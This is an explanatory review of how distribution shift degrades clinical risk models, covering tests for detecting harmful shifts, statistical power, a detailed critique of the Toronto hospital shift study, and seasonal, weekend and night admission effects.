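Tests of performance have the opposite problem. They can miss real drops, because their precision depends mainly on the number of deaths. Consider a model with an AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 target patients, 50 of whom die. By a standard approximation, the standard error is 0.038, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.87. If the true AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.75, a one-sided 5% test will miss the drop about six times in ten, even if the evaluator knows the source AUROC exactly. A test with about an 80% chance of detecting the drop (its **power**)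 needs roughly 200 deaths among 4,000 patients.

The invented hospital has 400 deaths among its winter test patients and 280 among its summer ones. The fall in the model's score from 0.86 to 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss of 0.01 from training on summer instead of winter patients is much less certain. Both models are tested on the same winter patients, which cancels some of the random error, but the evaluator should still resample those patients many times to see how much the 0.01 varies. Repeating the training would show how much of the loss comes from random variation between training runs.

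Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN*, a study of methods for auditing clinical models on synthetic data, that an audit can find no disparity either because none exists or because the group was too small for the test to detect one. The printed result looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports "no significant drop" should also report the smallest drop the test could reliably have found.

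### Tests aimed at harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a test that ignores differences in the data and looks only at the model's losses. A loss is a penalty for each prediction, such as 1 for a wrong alert decision and 0 for a right one, and the risk R is the average loss. The test raises an alarm when:

lower bound on R(target) > upper bound on R(source) + tolerance

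Suppose the model makes the wrong alert decision for 12% of summer patients, with an upper bound of 13%, and the hospital will tolerate an increase of 3 percentage points. The alarm sounds once the lower bound for winter patients passes 16% (13% plus 3 points). Until then, the hospital lacks firm evidence that the error rate has risen by more than it agreed to accept.

The bounds have to allow for repeated checks. A hospital that runs an independent 5% test on each month's patients has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the hospital can check as often as it likes while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. In one experiment, they added increasing amounts of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

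The method needs outcomes, although they can arrive late, and a loss that can be averaged over individual patients. Errors at an alert threshold qualify, as does the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, but AUROC does not fit directly because it compares patients in pairs. For populations that keep changing, the method tracks the average risk (expected loss) since monitoring began, so it can miss two months of poor performance if the other ten were good.

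Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, tests for harmful shift without using the target patients' outcomes. It trains new models to agree with the original on source patients but disagree with it as often as possible on target patients. If the source data firmly establish how to classify the target patients, it is hard for a new model to disagree without also misclassifying source patients. If a new model can disagree easily, the source data support more than one classification, and the original model's predictions are less trustworthy. The evaluator repeats the process with held-out source patients in place of the target patients to find the normal rate of disagreement, then checks whether the rate for target patients is unusually high.

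On heart-disease records from several countries, one version of Detectron detected the change between populations in 45% of trials with 10 patients, 88% with 20 and 100% with 50. A test on the model's output alone detected it in 13%, 22% and 46%. This is a large gain for a hospital with few target patients. However, accuracy was known to drop on every dataset tested, so the trials did not show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts.

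In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a successor, D3M, on both kinds of shift. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the model's final layer and measures how much their predictions diverge, so it needs no retraining at the hospital. The researchers trained a model to predict death within 14 days on internal medicine patients from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, raised the alarm. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore fewer false alarms. On small samples of the heart-disease data, its results varied widely between runs. With 50 patients, its detection rate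 averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

CALD, a November 2026 method, applies the idea to models that read a whole table of training patients as part of their input. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) report that across 14 datasets it gave the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. Its mathematical guarantee limiting false alarms applies only when the new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it does not cover harmless shifts. The proof that CALD detects shifts holds only for extreme ones, and its central condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

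Another approach is to collect only a few outcomes and estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by using a second model to guess the missing outcomes and the known outcomes to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the error rate based on guesses is 10% among 5,000 patients with unknown outcomes. Among 300 patients with known outcomes, the error rate is 9% based on guesses but 13% based on the actual outcomes. The corrected estimate is 10% + (13% − 9%), or 14%.

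The correction works no matter how bad the guesses are, but it assumes that the 300 patients are a random sample of the target population, so a hospital would have to choose them at random and wait for all their outcomes. If it used whichever outcomes came in first, it would mostly get patients who died or went home quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language models and telecommunications, so its value for hospital records has not yet been shown.

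### Do measured shifts track performance?

A label-free detector does not measure harm, but it would still be a useful warning if large data shifts usually came with large drops in performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, looked for this link in 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions, of which 2.91% ended in death. They divided the admissions into 12 yearly batches from 2008 to 2019 and measured how much the patients' characteristics and grouped diagnosis and procedure codes differed between years. They also trained models on each year and tested them on every year. They then sorted the years into two clusters twice, first by similarity of data and then by similarity of model performance.

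The two sets of clusters nearly matched. In one comparison, the data split the years into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and a performance measure split them into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019, so only 2014 was grouped differently. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groupings match more closely than expected by chance, gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for every performance measure of one type of model. For the other type, one of twelve results was not significant.

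This evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The test treats the 12 years as independent observations, but the data contain essentially one event, the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. Any two quantities that each changed once around 2014 would pass the same test, even if they were unrelated. A causal link is plausible because the models relied on the codes that changed. But a single harmful change cannot show how often a detected shift is harmless, which a hospital needs to know before acting on an alarm.

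Fernández-Narro and colleagues had to estimate each admission year from MIMIC-IV's three-year groups, so their dates could be off by a year either way. They acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper than it was, but their main conclusions held when they used the three-year groups instead.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged. It found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed, and that detecting a change depended heavily on sample size.

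### Choosing a measure and a tolerable loss

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down the reason for the split, the performance measure and the largest acceptable drop in performance. Otherwise, it is easy to accept whatever drop appears.

An evaluator should choose a measure that matches the decision the prediction supports. For sepsis alerts, Roy and colleagues recommend the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate, because missing a case can delay treatment by hours and staff can respond to only a limited number of alarms. AUROC does not show how many patients a model misses at the threshold a hospital uses.

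Suppose the model's AUROC at the invented hospital had stayed at 0.86 in winter, but every predicted risk had risen. The hospital sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. In summer, these alerts flag 60% of patients who die and 10% of survivors. Of the 8,000 winter patients, 400 die.

| | Expected at summer rates | Winter result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 240 | 300 |
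| Deaths missed | 160 | 100 |
| False alerts | 760 | 1,520 |

The model ranks patients as well as before and misses fewer deaths, but staff receive twice as many false alerts and may start to ignore them. Whether this counts as harm depends on how many alerts the ward can handle. Raising the threshold would restore the summer rates without retraining the model. The evaluator should therefore report errors at the original threshold, to show what would happen if the system were left unchanged. They should also report errors at a fixed alert rate, to show whether a new threshold would solve the problem.

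A tolerance is useful only if the data can show whether the model has exceeded it. Suppose the hospital allows the share of deaths the model misses to rise by at most 5 percentage points. With 280 summer deaths and 400 winter deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends about 7.5 points either side of the estimate. The evaluator could call the shift harmful only if the share missed rose by more than 12.5 points, and tolerable only if it fell by at least 2.5. Any result in between would be inconclusive. Halving the interval takes about four times as many deaths, so the evaluator should do this calculation before training any models, while it is still possible to add years of records or another hospital.

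## What happened when the patients of seven Toronto hospitals were split in these ways?

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues trained a death-risk model on one group of Toronto patients and tested it on another, and reported the results in March 2023 in *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment of clinical AI models*. They split patients by season, hour and weekday of admission, type of hospital, age, sex and where the patient came from. The final paper, published in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2025, used a different shift detector and a different set of splits, and some findings changed from the 2023 version.

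| | 2023 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stated size | 109,802 hospital stays | 143,049 patients |
| Stated period | 2015 to 2020 | January 2010 to August 2020 |
| Test in the shift detector | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy |
| Season, hour and weekday splits | Yes | Not in the main text |
| Splits by change of laboratory test | No | Yes |

The preprint and the 2025 version probably share most or all of their records, so the 2025 results are a new analysis rather than independent confirmation. The preprint's table of patient characteristics adds up to 143,049 stays, exactly the 2025 total. In a second version of the preprint, posted in May 2023, Subasri and colleagues kept the figure of 109,802 but changed the period to 2010–2020.

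The 143,049 "patients" are almost certainly hospital stays too. According to the preprint's table, the average stay followed about 0.8 earlier stays by the same person, so many people appear more than once. The second version reports that no stay appears in both the training and test data, but not whether any person does.

### The hospitals and the model

All the patients were on general internal medicine wards, in five academic hospitals and two community hospitals. The preprint's tables give the following totals for each hospital type.

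| | Academic | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 100,323 | 42,726 |
| Stays that ended in death | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Patients admitted from a nursing home | about 7% | about 14% |
| Deaths of patients with a tumour | about 1,400 | about 370 |

The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within two weeks and updates that estimate every day. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence in order. Here, the sequence is daily averages of 91 inputs over up to six days. The predicted outcome includes deaths in intensive care but not deaths after discharge.

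When a value was missing, the researchers carried the last measurement forward or, if there was none, filled the gap with a later one. If they did exactly this, the model received information from the future. For example, if a patient first had a troponin test on day three, the result would also appear in the data for days one and two, before anyone had ordered the test. Subasri and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which is an inference from their methods. It would probably raise scores for both source and target patients, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the differences between them.

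The scores are also not calibrated risks. During training, the researchers weighted each death by the number of survivors per death. With nine survivors per death, this multiplies the predicted odds by about nine, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of about 50%. The ranking of patients hardly changes, so AUROC is still meaningful. But a hospital could not use the raw scores as probabilities, and neither version's main text reports calibration.

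### How the researchers made the splits

The team built its splits with CyclOps, open-source software from the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. *CyclOps* (Krishnan, Subasri and colleagues, 2022) describes one component that divides the data into source and target groups, a second that reduces each record to a few numbers, and a third that tests whether the two groups differ. In the Toronto study, the second component was the prediction model itself, so the third compared the model's predictions for the two groups.

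To make a split, the user names a column in the data and lists which values belong to the source and which to the target. Vector Institute's documentation page, *cyclops.monitor.clinical_applicator.ClinicalShiftApplicator*, lists ready-made splits by time, month, hospital type, age and sex, and an option for users to write their own rules. It lists no settings for matching the number of patients, balancing calendar years or keeping all of a person's stays on one side, so an evaluator has to do these separately.

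The preprint used six splits in both directions:

| Split | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Season | November to February | June to August |
| Hour of admission | 7:30 to 19:30 | 19:30 to 7:30 |
| Day of admission | Monday to Friday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Hospital type | Five academic hospitals | Two community hospitals |
| Nursing home | Admitted from one | Not admitted from one |
| Acute-care transfer | Admitted from another acute-care institution | Not admitted from one |

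For sex and age, the researchers trained the model on everyone and tested it on one group at a time: men, women, and patients aged 18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65 or over. The source data already contain each target group, so these are subgroup results rather than out-of-distribution splits. The 2025 paper acknowledges "possible source-target overlap" in its splits by age, sex and admission source.

The paper describes the season split inconsistently. According to the methods section, the researchers trained models on winter and tested them on summer, and the reverse. According to the results table, they trained on all months except winter and tested on winter, and did the same for summer. The second design is easier for the model because patients from November to February have more in common with those from October and March than with those from July.

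### What the preprint found

The researchers called a shift harmful if the detector found a significant difference between source and target predictions (p < 0.05), so any detectable shift counted as harmful. They also checked performance and listed five directions in which the detector raised an alarm and performance dropped.

| Trained on | Tested on | Alarm and drop | AUROC change | AUPRC change |
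|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community hospitals | Academic hospitals | Yes | −4.0 | −6.8 |
| Academic hospitals | Community hospitals | No | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| Day | Night | Yes | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| Night | Day | No | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| Not from nursing home | From nursing home | Yes | Not tabulated | Not tabulated |
| From nursing home | Not from nursing home | No | Not tabulated | Not tabulated |
| Acute-care transfers | Other patients | Yes | Not tabulated | Not tabulated |
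| Other patients | Acute-care transfers | Yes | Not tabulated | Not tabulated |
| All but winter | Winter | No | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| All but summer | Summer | No | +0.8 | +1.0 |

The preprint gives the changes as percentages. These are probably percentage points, so a change of −4.0 would mean that AUROC fell by 0.04.

The detector found no harmful shift for season or sex. It flagged a shift for patients aged 45 to 64 that was "harmful" by the preprint's definition, but the model's AUROC for them did not fall.

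The paper shows the results for weekdays and weekends only in a graph. It doesn't list either direction of this split among the five harmful ones, so presumably neither produced both an alarm and a drop, but the paper doesn't say so.

The season result is limited by sample size, because the detector used at most 1,000 target patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reaches significance only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least about 0.06 at some point, so it would usually miss a smaller change. The performance figures are more reassuring, since AUROC was slightly higher in both winter and summer than in the source months, but they come from the easier version of the split.

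The tests can also produce false alarms. The preprint describes 18 comparisons, counting each direction and each age and sex group. Even if none of the groups differed, testing at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. The largest drops are unlikely to be false alarms, but a single flag, such as the one for ages 45 to 64, could be.

### Were night patients harder to predict?

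Subasri and colleagues concluded that models trained on daytime patients do not generalise well to night patients. Their results for models trained on night patients and tested on daytime patients suggest another explanation.

As in the summer and winter example, adding the changes in both directions gives the total loss from transfer:

Day and night: −1.9 + 1.6 = −0.3

Hospital type: −4.0 − 1.1 = −5.1

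If training on the other group lowers AUROC equally for day and night patients, it does so by only 0.15 points, and night patients are 1.75 points harder to predict whichever group the model trained on. A hospital would then gain very little AUROC by retraining its model on night patients.

The AUPRC result is less clear. The two changes add up to −5.6 + 3.0 = −2.6 points, which suggests some real loss of performance among the patients the model ranks highest. The preprint's table has no margins of error, so neither total is precise. Still, the day-to-night drop alone is poor evidence that the model learned something about daytime patients that doesn't hold at night.

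The hospital-type result is better supported. Moving between academic and community hospitals lowered AUROC by 5.1 points over the two directions and AUPRC by 10.0 points. In an earlier test in the CyclOps paper, which used a different type of model and 17,365 records, a model trained on community hospitals also did worse in academic ones. This suggests the result isn't limited to one type of model, but the test used data from the same seven hospitals, so it doesn't show whether the result applies in other cities.

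Adding diagnosis codes to the inputs reduced most of these drops. The drop from community to academic hospitals shrank from 4.0 points of AUROC to 0.9, and the drop from day to night shrank from 1.9 to 0.8. This fits the idea that a different mix of illnesses causes part of the problem. Using the codes may not be practical, because a model making daily predictions would not yet have the final ones. Adding them also widened the performance gaps between many diagnostic groups.

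### Why did community-trained models do worse in academic hospitals?

The preprint gives several possible reasons. When models trained on community hospitals were tested at academic ones, performance fell most for patients with tumours, who are much more common there. This fits the direction of the result, because a model trained on community hospitals has at most about 370 tumour deaths to learn from, compared with up to 1,400 for one trained on academic hospitals.

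The researchers also suggest that nursing-home patients play a part, since community hospitals admit more of them and models trained without such patients did worse on them. But that would predict poor transfer for the academic-trained model, because academic hospitals have fewer nursing-home patients. That model transferred well. The community-trained model was trained on plenty of nursing-home patients and then tested at hospitals with fewer of them, which resembles the shift that the preprint found did no harm.

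Subasri and colleagues note that hospital type coincides with location, describing the academic hospitals as central and the community hospitals as suburban. The split therefore cannot separate the effect of teaching and specialist care from that of neighbourhood. The overlap may not be complete, because the preprint elsewhere describes Hospital 2, an academic hospital, as suburban. With only two community hospitals, one unusual site could also produce much of the difference.

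The two groups also differ in size. The 2025 paper reports 2.35 academic stays for every community stay but does not discuss whether this affected the result, so what follows is an inference. A smaller training set may hurt a model's performance more on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones. Equal harm on both would cancel out, because each change in the table compares the same model on two groups of patients. The academic-trained model also had data from five hospitals instead of two. Retraining it on a set as small as the community one, drawn from only two hospitals at a time, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

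The imbalance is far greater for acute-care transfers, which make up about 1% of stays. Going by the preprint's rounded percentages, there were roughly 1,200 transfers and more than 140,000 other stays. If a fifth of the transfers went into the in-distribution test, as the second version describes, that test contained only about 240 stays, so the finding of harm in both directions depends on a noisy comparison group.

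### Problems with scaling and tuning

In the preprint, the researchers scaled the training, validation and test data separately, each by its own average and standard deviation. They do not discuss how this affected their splits but, judging by the arithmetic, it could hide some shifts and create others.

Age is the clearest example. The average patient in the study was 67.8 years old, with a standard deviation of 19.6. Suppose the group aged 18 to 29 has an average age of 24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. A 25-year-old in this group is then slightly older than average:

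(25 − 24) / 3.5 = 0.29

In the full training data, a value of 0.29 corresponds to an age of 67.8 + 0.29 × 19.6, or about 73, so the model would treat the 25-year-old as a 73-year-old. If the researchers scaled age this way, the scaling would partly explain poor results for a young group.

For the seasonal split, the same scaling step would help the model by removing average differences between winter and summer patients. The absence of a seasonal shift is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the winter patients' data had been scaled with summer figures. The 2025 paper's main text does not describe how the researchers scaled the data.

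According to the second version of the preprint, the researchers trained the model for each out-of-distribution test on source patients, tuned it on a fifth of the target patients and tested it on another fifth. A hospital facing a population for the first time would have no such patients to tune with, so the tuning probably made the drops in performance smaller than they would be in use. The tuning also means that the source and target scores may come from slightly different models, so the totals for transfer loss are approximate.

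The p-values for performance also need care. The preprint reports that AUROC for patients aged 45 to 64 fell significantly when models moved from community to academic hospitals (p = 0.0079). It used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two sets of numbers together and checks whether one set tends to be lower. Two sets of five numbers can interleave in 252 ways, and 2/252 is 0.0079, so the test probably compared five training runs with five others. The second version mentions five repetitions. If so, the result shows that the drop recurs when researchers retrain the model, but not that it would recur with new patients.

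### What changed in the 2025 paper

The 2025 paper again found that models transferred successfully from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. It also found data shifts for patients from nursing homes and acute-care institutions, but none for sex. Among patients under 65, the data from younger groups differed more from the source data.

The main text omits results for season, hour and weekday without explanation. The second version of the preprint kept all three splits and the same list of five harmful directions, so the change came later. Anyone citing the Toronto study on night admissions or seasons is relying on the preprint.

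The results by age are hard to reconcile with the earlier version. When models moved from community to academic hospitals, the 2025 paper reports these changes:

| Patients | AUROC change | AUPRC change |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Younger | +0.07 | −0.26 |

In the preprint, the group whose AUROC fell was patients aged 45 to 64. In the 2025 paper, AUROC fell for patients aged 65 or over and rose for younger patients. The large drop in AUPRC for younger patients may have occurred only because death was less common among them in academic hospitals, since AUPRC falls as the outcome becomes rarer. The paper does not give the death rates needed to check this.

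The new laboratory splits compared patients from before and after a change in testing. In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the detector found no shift. At Hospital 2, it found shifts when staff changed how often they ordered BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots). How often staff order a test can affect a model as much as the result does. But a before-and-after split at one hospital also reflects anything else that changed there at the same time.

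The paper gives inconsistent dates for these changes. It first dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, but then describes monitoring from March 2015 to July 2016 to cover the fall in D-dimer tests, and from September 2017 to January 2019 to cover the fall in BNP tests. One of the two passages must have the tests swapped, so it is unclear which change caused which drop.

Some of those drops were very large. After the change labelled BNP, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. BNP is a test for heart failure, so it is odd that the largest drop was for diseases of the nervous system. After the change labelled D-dimer, AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for tumours and 0.09 for circulatory diseases.

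Small patient groups may be the reason. The paper lists the number of source patients per target patient, and for D-dimer this ratio is 30.00 for tumours and circulatory diseases and 14.00 for digestive diseases. Whole numbers like these are typical of tiny groups, such as 60 patients against 2. The standard deviations beside the drops, mostly 0.02 to 0.06, come from repeated training runs and would not show whether there were too few patients.

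### The pandemic

For COVID-19, the researchers compared patients from before and during the pandemic, with about 20 earlier stays for each pandemic stay. The detector found no shift overall, but when they checked a moving 14-day window instead, it raised alarms in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over several months can hide a brief disruption, so the length of the target period can determine whether the detector finds a shift.

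The researchers then compared an unchanged model with one they updated whenever the detector raised an alarm. The 2025 paper reports that updating improved AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. A similar Toronto model in the CyclOps paper scored 0.793 on patients from just before the pandemic. Such a large drop would be surprising when the detector found no overall shift, so the 0.44 may be a misprint.

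Even a smaller estimate of the gain would probably be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the best settings for the updates using the same months on which they reported the improvement. They tried many settings, including how much recent data to use and how strong an alarm to require.

### Which hospitals should a model learn from?

The researchers also tested remedies for the shift between hospital types. They trained models on all seven hospitals, on one type of hospital, or on all hospitals except one. They also fine-tuned trained models by adjusting only the last layer on data from the hospital where the model would be used.

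The two versions differ on the simplest remedy, training on all seven hospitals. In the preprint, this helped the academic hospitals slightly and made predictions worse for the community ones. In the 2025 paper, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 for each type. Training on community hospitals alone raised their AUROC by 0.05. The standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.03, so the 0.01 difference gives a community hospital little reason to prefer either approach.

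Fine-tuning a model for the right type of hospital improved results at every site except Hospital 2, which did best with a model trained on all the hospitals but Hospital 3. The preprint's patient table suggests that this result reflects a real difference between the two sites, although with so many strategies compared at each hospital, some combination was likely to come out ahead by luck.

| Patients receiving palliative care | Survived the stay | Died in hospital | Share who died |
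|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 | 151 | 56 | 27% |
| Hospital 3 | 50 | 313 | 86% |

According to Subasri and colleagues, palliative patients in Hospital 2's veterans' wing were less likely to die during their stay. At Hospital 3, palliative patients nearly always died during theirs. This looks like concept shift between two hospitals of the same type, which a split into academic and community hospitals puts in the same group.

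## Does the season, weekday or hour of admission change how well a model works?

In the Toronto preprint, AUROC did not fall in winter or summer, and the small drop at night seemed to come mostly from night patients being harder to predict. Research elsewhere on admissions, blood tests and chest pain helps explain why the changes were so small. It also suggests that a model that relies on when and how often staff order tests can fail when staff change their habits. The Toronto splits were poorly suited to detect this problem because the model used daily averages, which leave out the hour of each test.

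### What changes with the season

In *Simplicity within complexity*, Upshur, Moineddin and colleagues (2005) studied 6.56 million admissions to Ontario hospitals between 1988 and 2001. For each of the 52 most common diagnoses, they counted monthly admissions per 100,000 people and calculated how much of the variation the season could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Diagnosis | Variation explained by season |
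|---|---|
| Bronchiolitis (a chest infection in infants) | 0.95 |
| Pneumonia and flu | 0.88 |
| Osteoarthritis | 0.86 |
| Heart failure | 0.82 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.71 |
| Heart attack | 0.67 |
| Stroke | 0.31 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.26 |

Upshur and colleagues report 14 strongly, 19 moderately and 11 weakly seasonal diagnoses, which add up to only 44. Applying their cutoffs to their own table gives 14, 28 and 10, for a total of 52.

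A high figure means that the pattern is regular, but the pattern may still be small. Infections also don't explain every pattern. Osteoarthritis, for example, is probably on the list because hospitals schedule fewer joint replacements around holidays. A seasonal split therefore changes the shares of both planned surgery and pneumonia, which affect how many patients are at high risk.

Hospitals can admit more patients in winter without having a higher death rate. In *Trends in US Pediatric Hospital Admissions in 2020*, Pelletier, Rakkar and colleagues (2021) examined 5.4 million admissions to 49 American children's hospitals. Between 2010 and 2019, the hospitals together admitted a median of 47,116 children in January and 40,726 in July. Respiratory failure peaked in winter, but the number of deaths in hospital showed no significant seasonal pattern. If January has 16% more admissions than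 July but the same number of deaths, its death rate per admission is lower.

Winter also brings crowding, which might delay tests and treatment. *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays* (Walker, Mason and colleagues, 2017) compared each day's admissions and bed occupancy at four Oxford hospitals with the usual level for that weekday and year. Patients who arrived on unusually busy days were no more likely to die within 30 days. The study had no staffing data and did not examine whether crowding changes the timing of tests, which could affect how well a model works even if it does not affect the patient.

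Laboratory results drift over the year too. Muse, Placido and colleagues (2024), in *Seasonally adjusted laboratory reference intervals*, used Danish records to fit a yearly wave to each blood test, separately by age and sex:

seasonal shift = β₀ + β₁ × cos(2π × (week − θ) / 52)

Here β₁ is the height of the wave and θ sets the week in which it peaks. The researchers then moved the normal range for each test up or down with the wave. Suppose the fixed upper limit is 10 and the adjusted limit for January is 10.3. A January result of 10.2 is then high under the fixed range but normal under the adjusted one.

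Muse and colleagues trained models to recognise 35 heart and circulation diagnoses in 1.42 million hospital encounters, using the patient's sex and whether each of 23 test results was high, low or normal. Seasonal adjustment improved 24 of the 35 neural networks, in some cases by less than 0.1%. They reported a total gain of 14%. If this is the sum of the individual changes, the average gain was about 0.4 points of AUROC per diagnosis. The total was negative for another type of model.

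Muse and colleagues split their patients at random, so the training and test data both covered the whole year. Their results show that a full-year model gains very little from information about seasonal drift. They don't show what would happen to a model trained only in summer. Reducing every measurement to high, low or normal also hides most small shifts, so a model that uses exact values might be affected more, or might learn to adjust for them better.

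### Why a model can still rank patients well in winter

AUROC compares patients in pairs, so a change in the mix of illnesses changes how often each kind of pair occurs. If the model ranks every kind of pair about equally well, AUROC barely changes.

In an invented example, patients with respiratory infections account for 20% of deaths and 10% of survivors in summer, and 40% of deaths and 25% of survivors in winter.

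| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of pairs, summer | Share of pairs, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | Respiratory | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| Respiratory | Other | 85% | 18% | 30% |
| Other | Respiratory | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Other | Other | 82% | 72% | 45% |

The AUROC is 0.82 in both seasons, even though the share of respiratory patients has more than doubled.

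The winter AUROC would fall if the model got worse at ranking respiratory patients. Suppose a new strain of flu kills people whose records look fairly normal, and the model now ranks only 60% of the pairs in the top row correctly and 70% of those in the second. The winter AUROC would drop to 0.75. The same fault would lower the summer AUROC only to 0.79, because fewer pairs involve a respiratory death. A rise in winter infections therefore hurts the model's performance mainly when it already ranks those patients poorly, or when the illness itself changes.

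Even with a steady AUROC, the model may send many more alerts in winter, as in the earlier example of a fixed alert threshold.

### When a summer-to-winter split matches real use

The split is most realistic for a model built on a few months of data. For example, a hospital might replace its record system in April, train a model on the new data until September and start using it in October. By running the same split on its old records, the hospital could estimate in advance how much worse the model would perform in its first flu season. A hospital with several years of data would learn more from a graded split.

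If a model takes the month as an input and is trained only on data from June, July and August, the value for December never appears in its training data. How the model treats that value then depends on arbitrary details of the training method. The evaluator should remove the month from the inputs before running the split, or report results with and without it.

The calendar can also be a poor guide to which infections were circulating. Pelletier and colleagues found that admissions to American children's hospitals in April 2020 were 45% below the usual level for that month, and that bronchiolitis had already fallen to its summer rate. That spring's records would have included few chest infections for a model to learn from. An evaluator concerned about respiratory illness could define the source and target periods by the share of flu tests that are positive, instead of by month.

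### Why do more weekend patients die?

Patients admitted at weekends die more often than those admitted on weekdays, and the British government has used this "weekend effect" to argue for seven-day hospital services. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the cause matters for prediction.

Weekend patients may be sicker than weekday patients. If their records show it, a model trained on weekdays will correctly give them higher scores, and the change is mostly covariate shift. A weekend shortage of staff or scans would cause concept shift, and the model would underestimate patients' risk. Staff may also order tests for different reasons at weekends, which would change what the presence of a test in the record implies, even if it didn't affect survival.

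Walker and colleagues tried to separate the effects of illness and staffing on deaths among 503,938 emergency admissions between 2006 and 2014. Of the patients admitted at the weekend, 5.1% died within 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those admitted on weekdays. About half of the admissions had results for all 15 routine blood tests the researchers wanted to use. The table shows how much higher the risk of death was for these patients than for similar patients admitted on a Wednesday.

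| Adjusted for | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Age, diagnosis and other administrative data | 11% | 11% |
| The same, plus 15 blood tests | 7% | 5% |

The blood results explained an estimated 33% of the excess on Saturdays, 52% on Sundays and 87% on public holidays. The Saturday figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 70%. Fewer people came in at weekends, and the number with normal blood results fell most. Patients were therefore sicker on average, even though there was no rush of very sick people.

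The researchers concluded that staffing was unlikely to be the main cause. Hospitals run a similar service on public holidays and at weekends, yet the blood tests accounted for nearly all of the holiday excess. The remaining weekend excess fell mainly on patients who arrived between 11 am and 3 pm, even though staffing is low all weekend.

This conclusion warrants caution. Walker and colleagues compared busy Saturdays with ordinary Saturdays, which would not reveal whether a hospital is short of staff every Saturday. They also accepted blood results from up to two days after admission, so some results may reflect care the patient had already received. On the other hand, they had no data on vital signs, which might have explained more of the excess.

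They also tested whether each of 15 blood results had the same link with death at weekends as on weekdays, which is their most useful check for prediction models. They found differences for only two, both liver tests, and those were small. A model trained on weekday blood results should therefore work fairly well on weekend ones.

The unexplained excess would hardly affect the ranking either. If every weekend patient's risk is 6% higher than the record suggests, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% really has a risk of 5.3%, and one with a predicted risk of 20% has 21.2%. Their order is the same, so AUROC does not change. Calibration gets slightly worse, but an evaluator would need about 1,100 weekend deaths before a 6% excess reached two standard errors, so a test of one hospital's model can easily miss it.

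### A chest-pain score by day, night and weekend

Delays may do more harm in heart disease, where minutes matter. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* (Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of more than 14 million patients with heart attacks and related conditions, in which the odds of dying in hospital were 6% higher for weekend admissions. The paper tests whether the HEART score, a common risk score, still works outside office hours.

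The HEART score gives a patient 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. Researchers tested it on 2,800 adults who came to the emergency department of an Istanbul hospital between 2020 and 2025. Within 30 days, 402 of them had died or had a heart attack, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

| Comparison | First group's AUROC | Second group's AUROC | 95% interval for second minus first |
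|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and weekend | 0.839 | 0.803 | −0.082 to +0.012 |
| Day and night | 0.810 | 0.843 | −0.011 to +0.076 |
| Weekday working hours and all other times | 0.821 | 0.830 | −0.041 to +0.058 |

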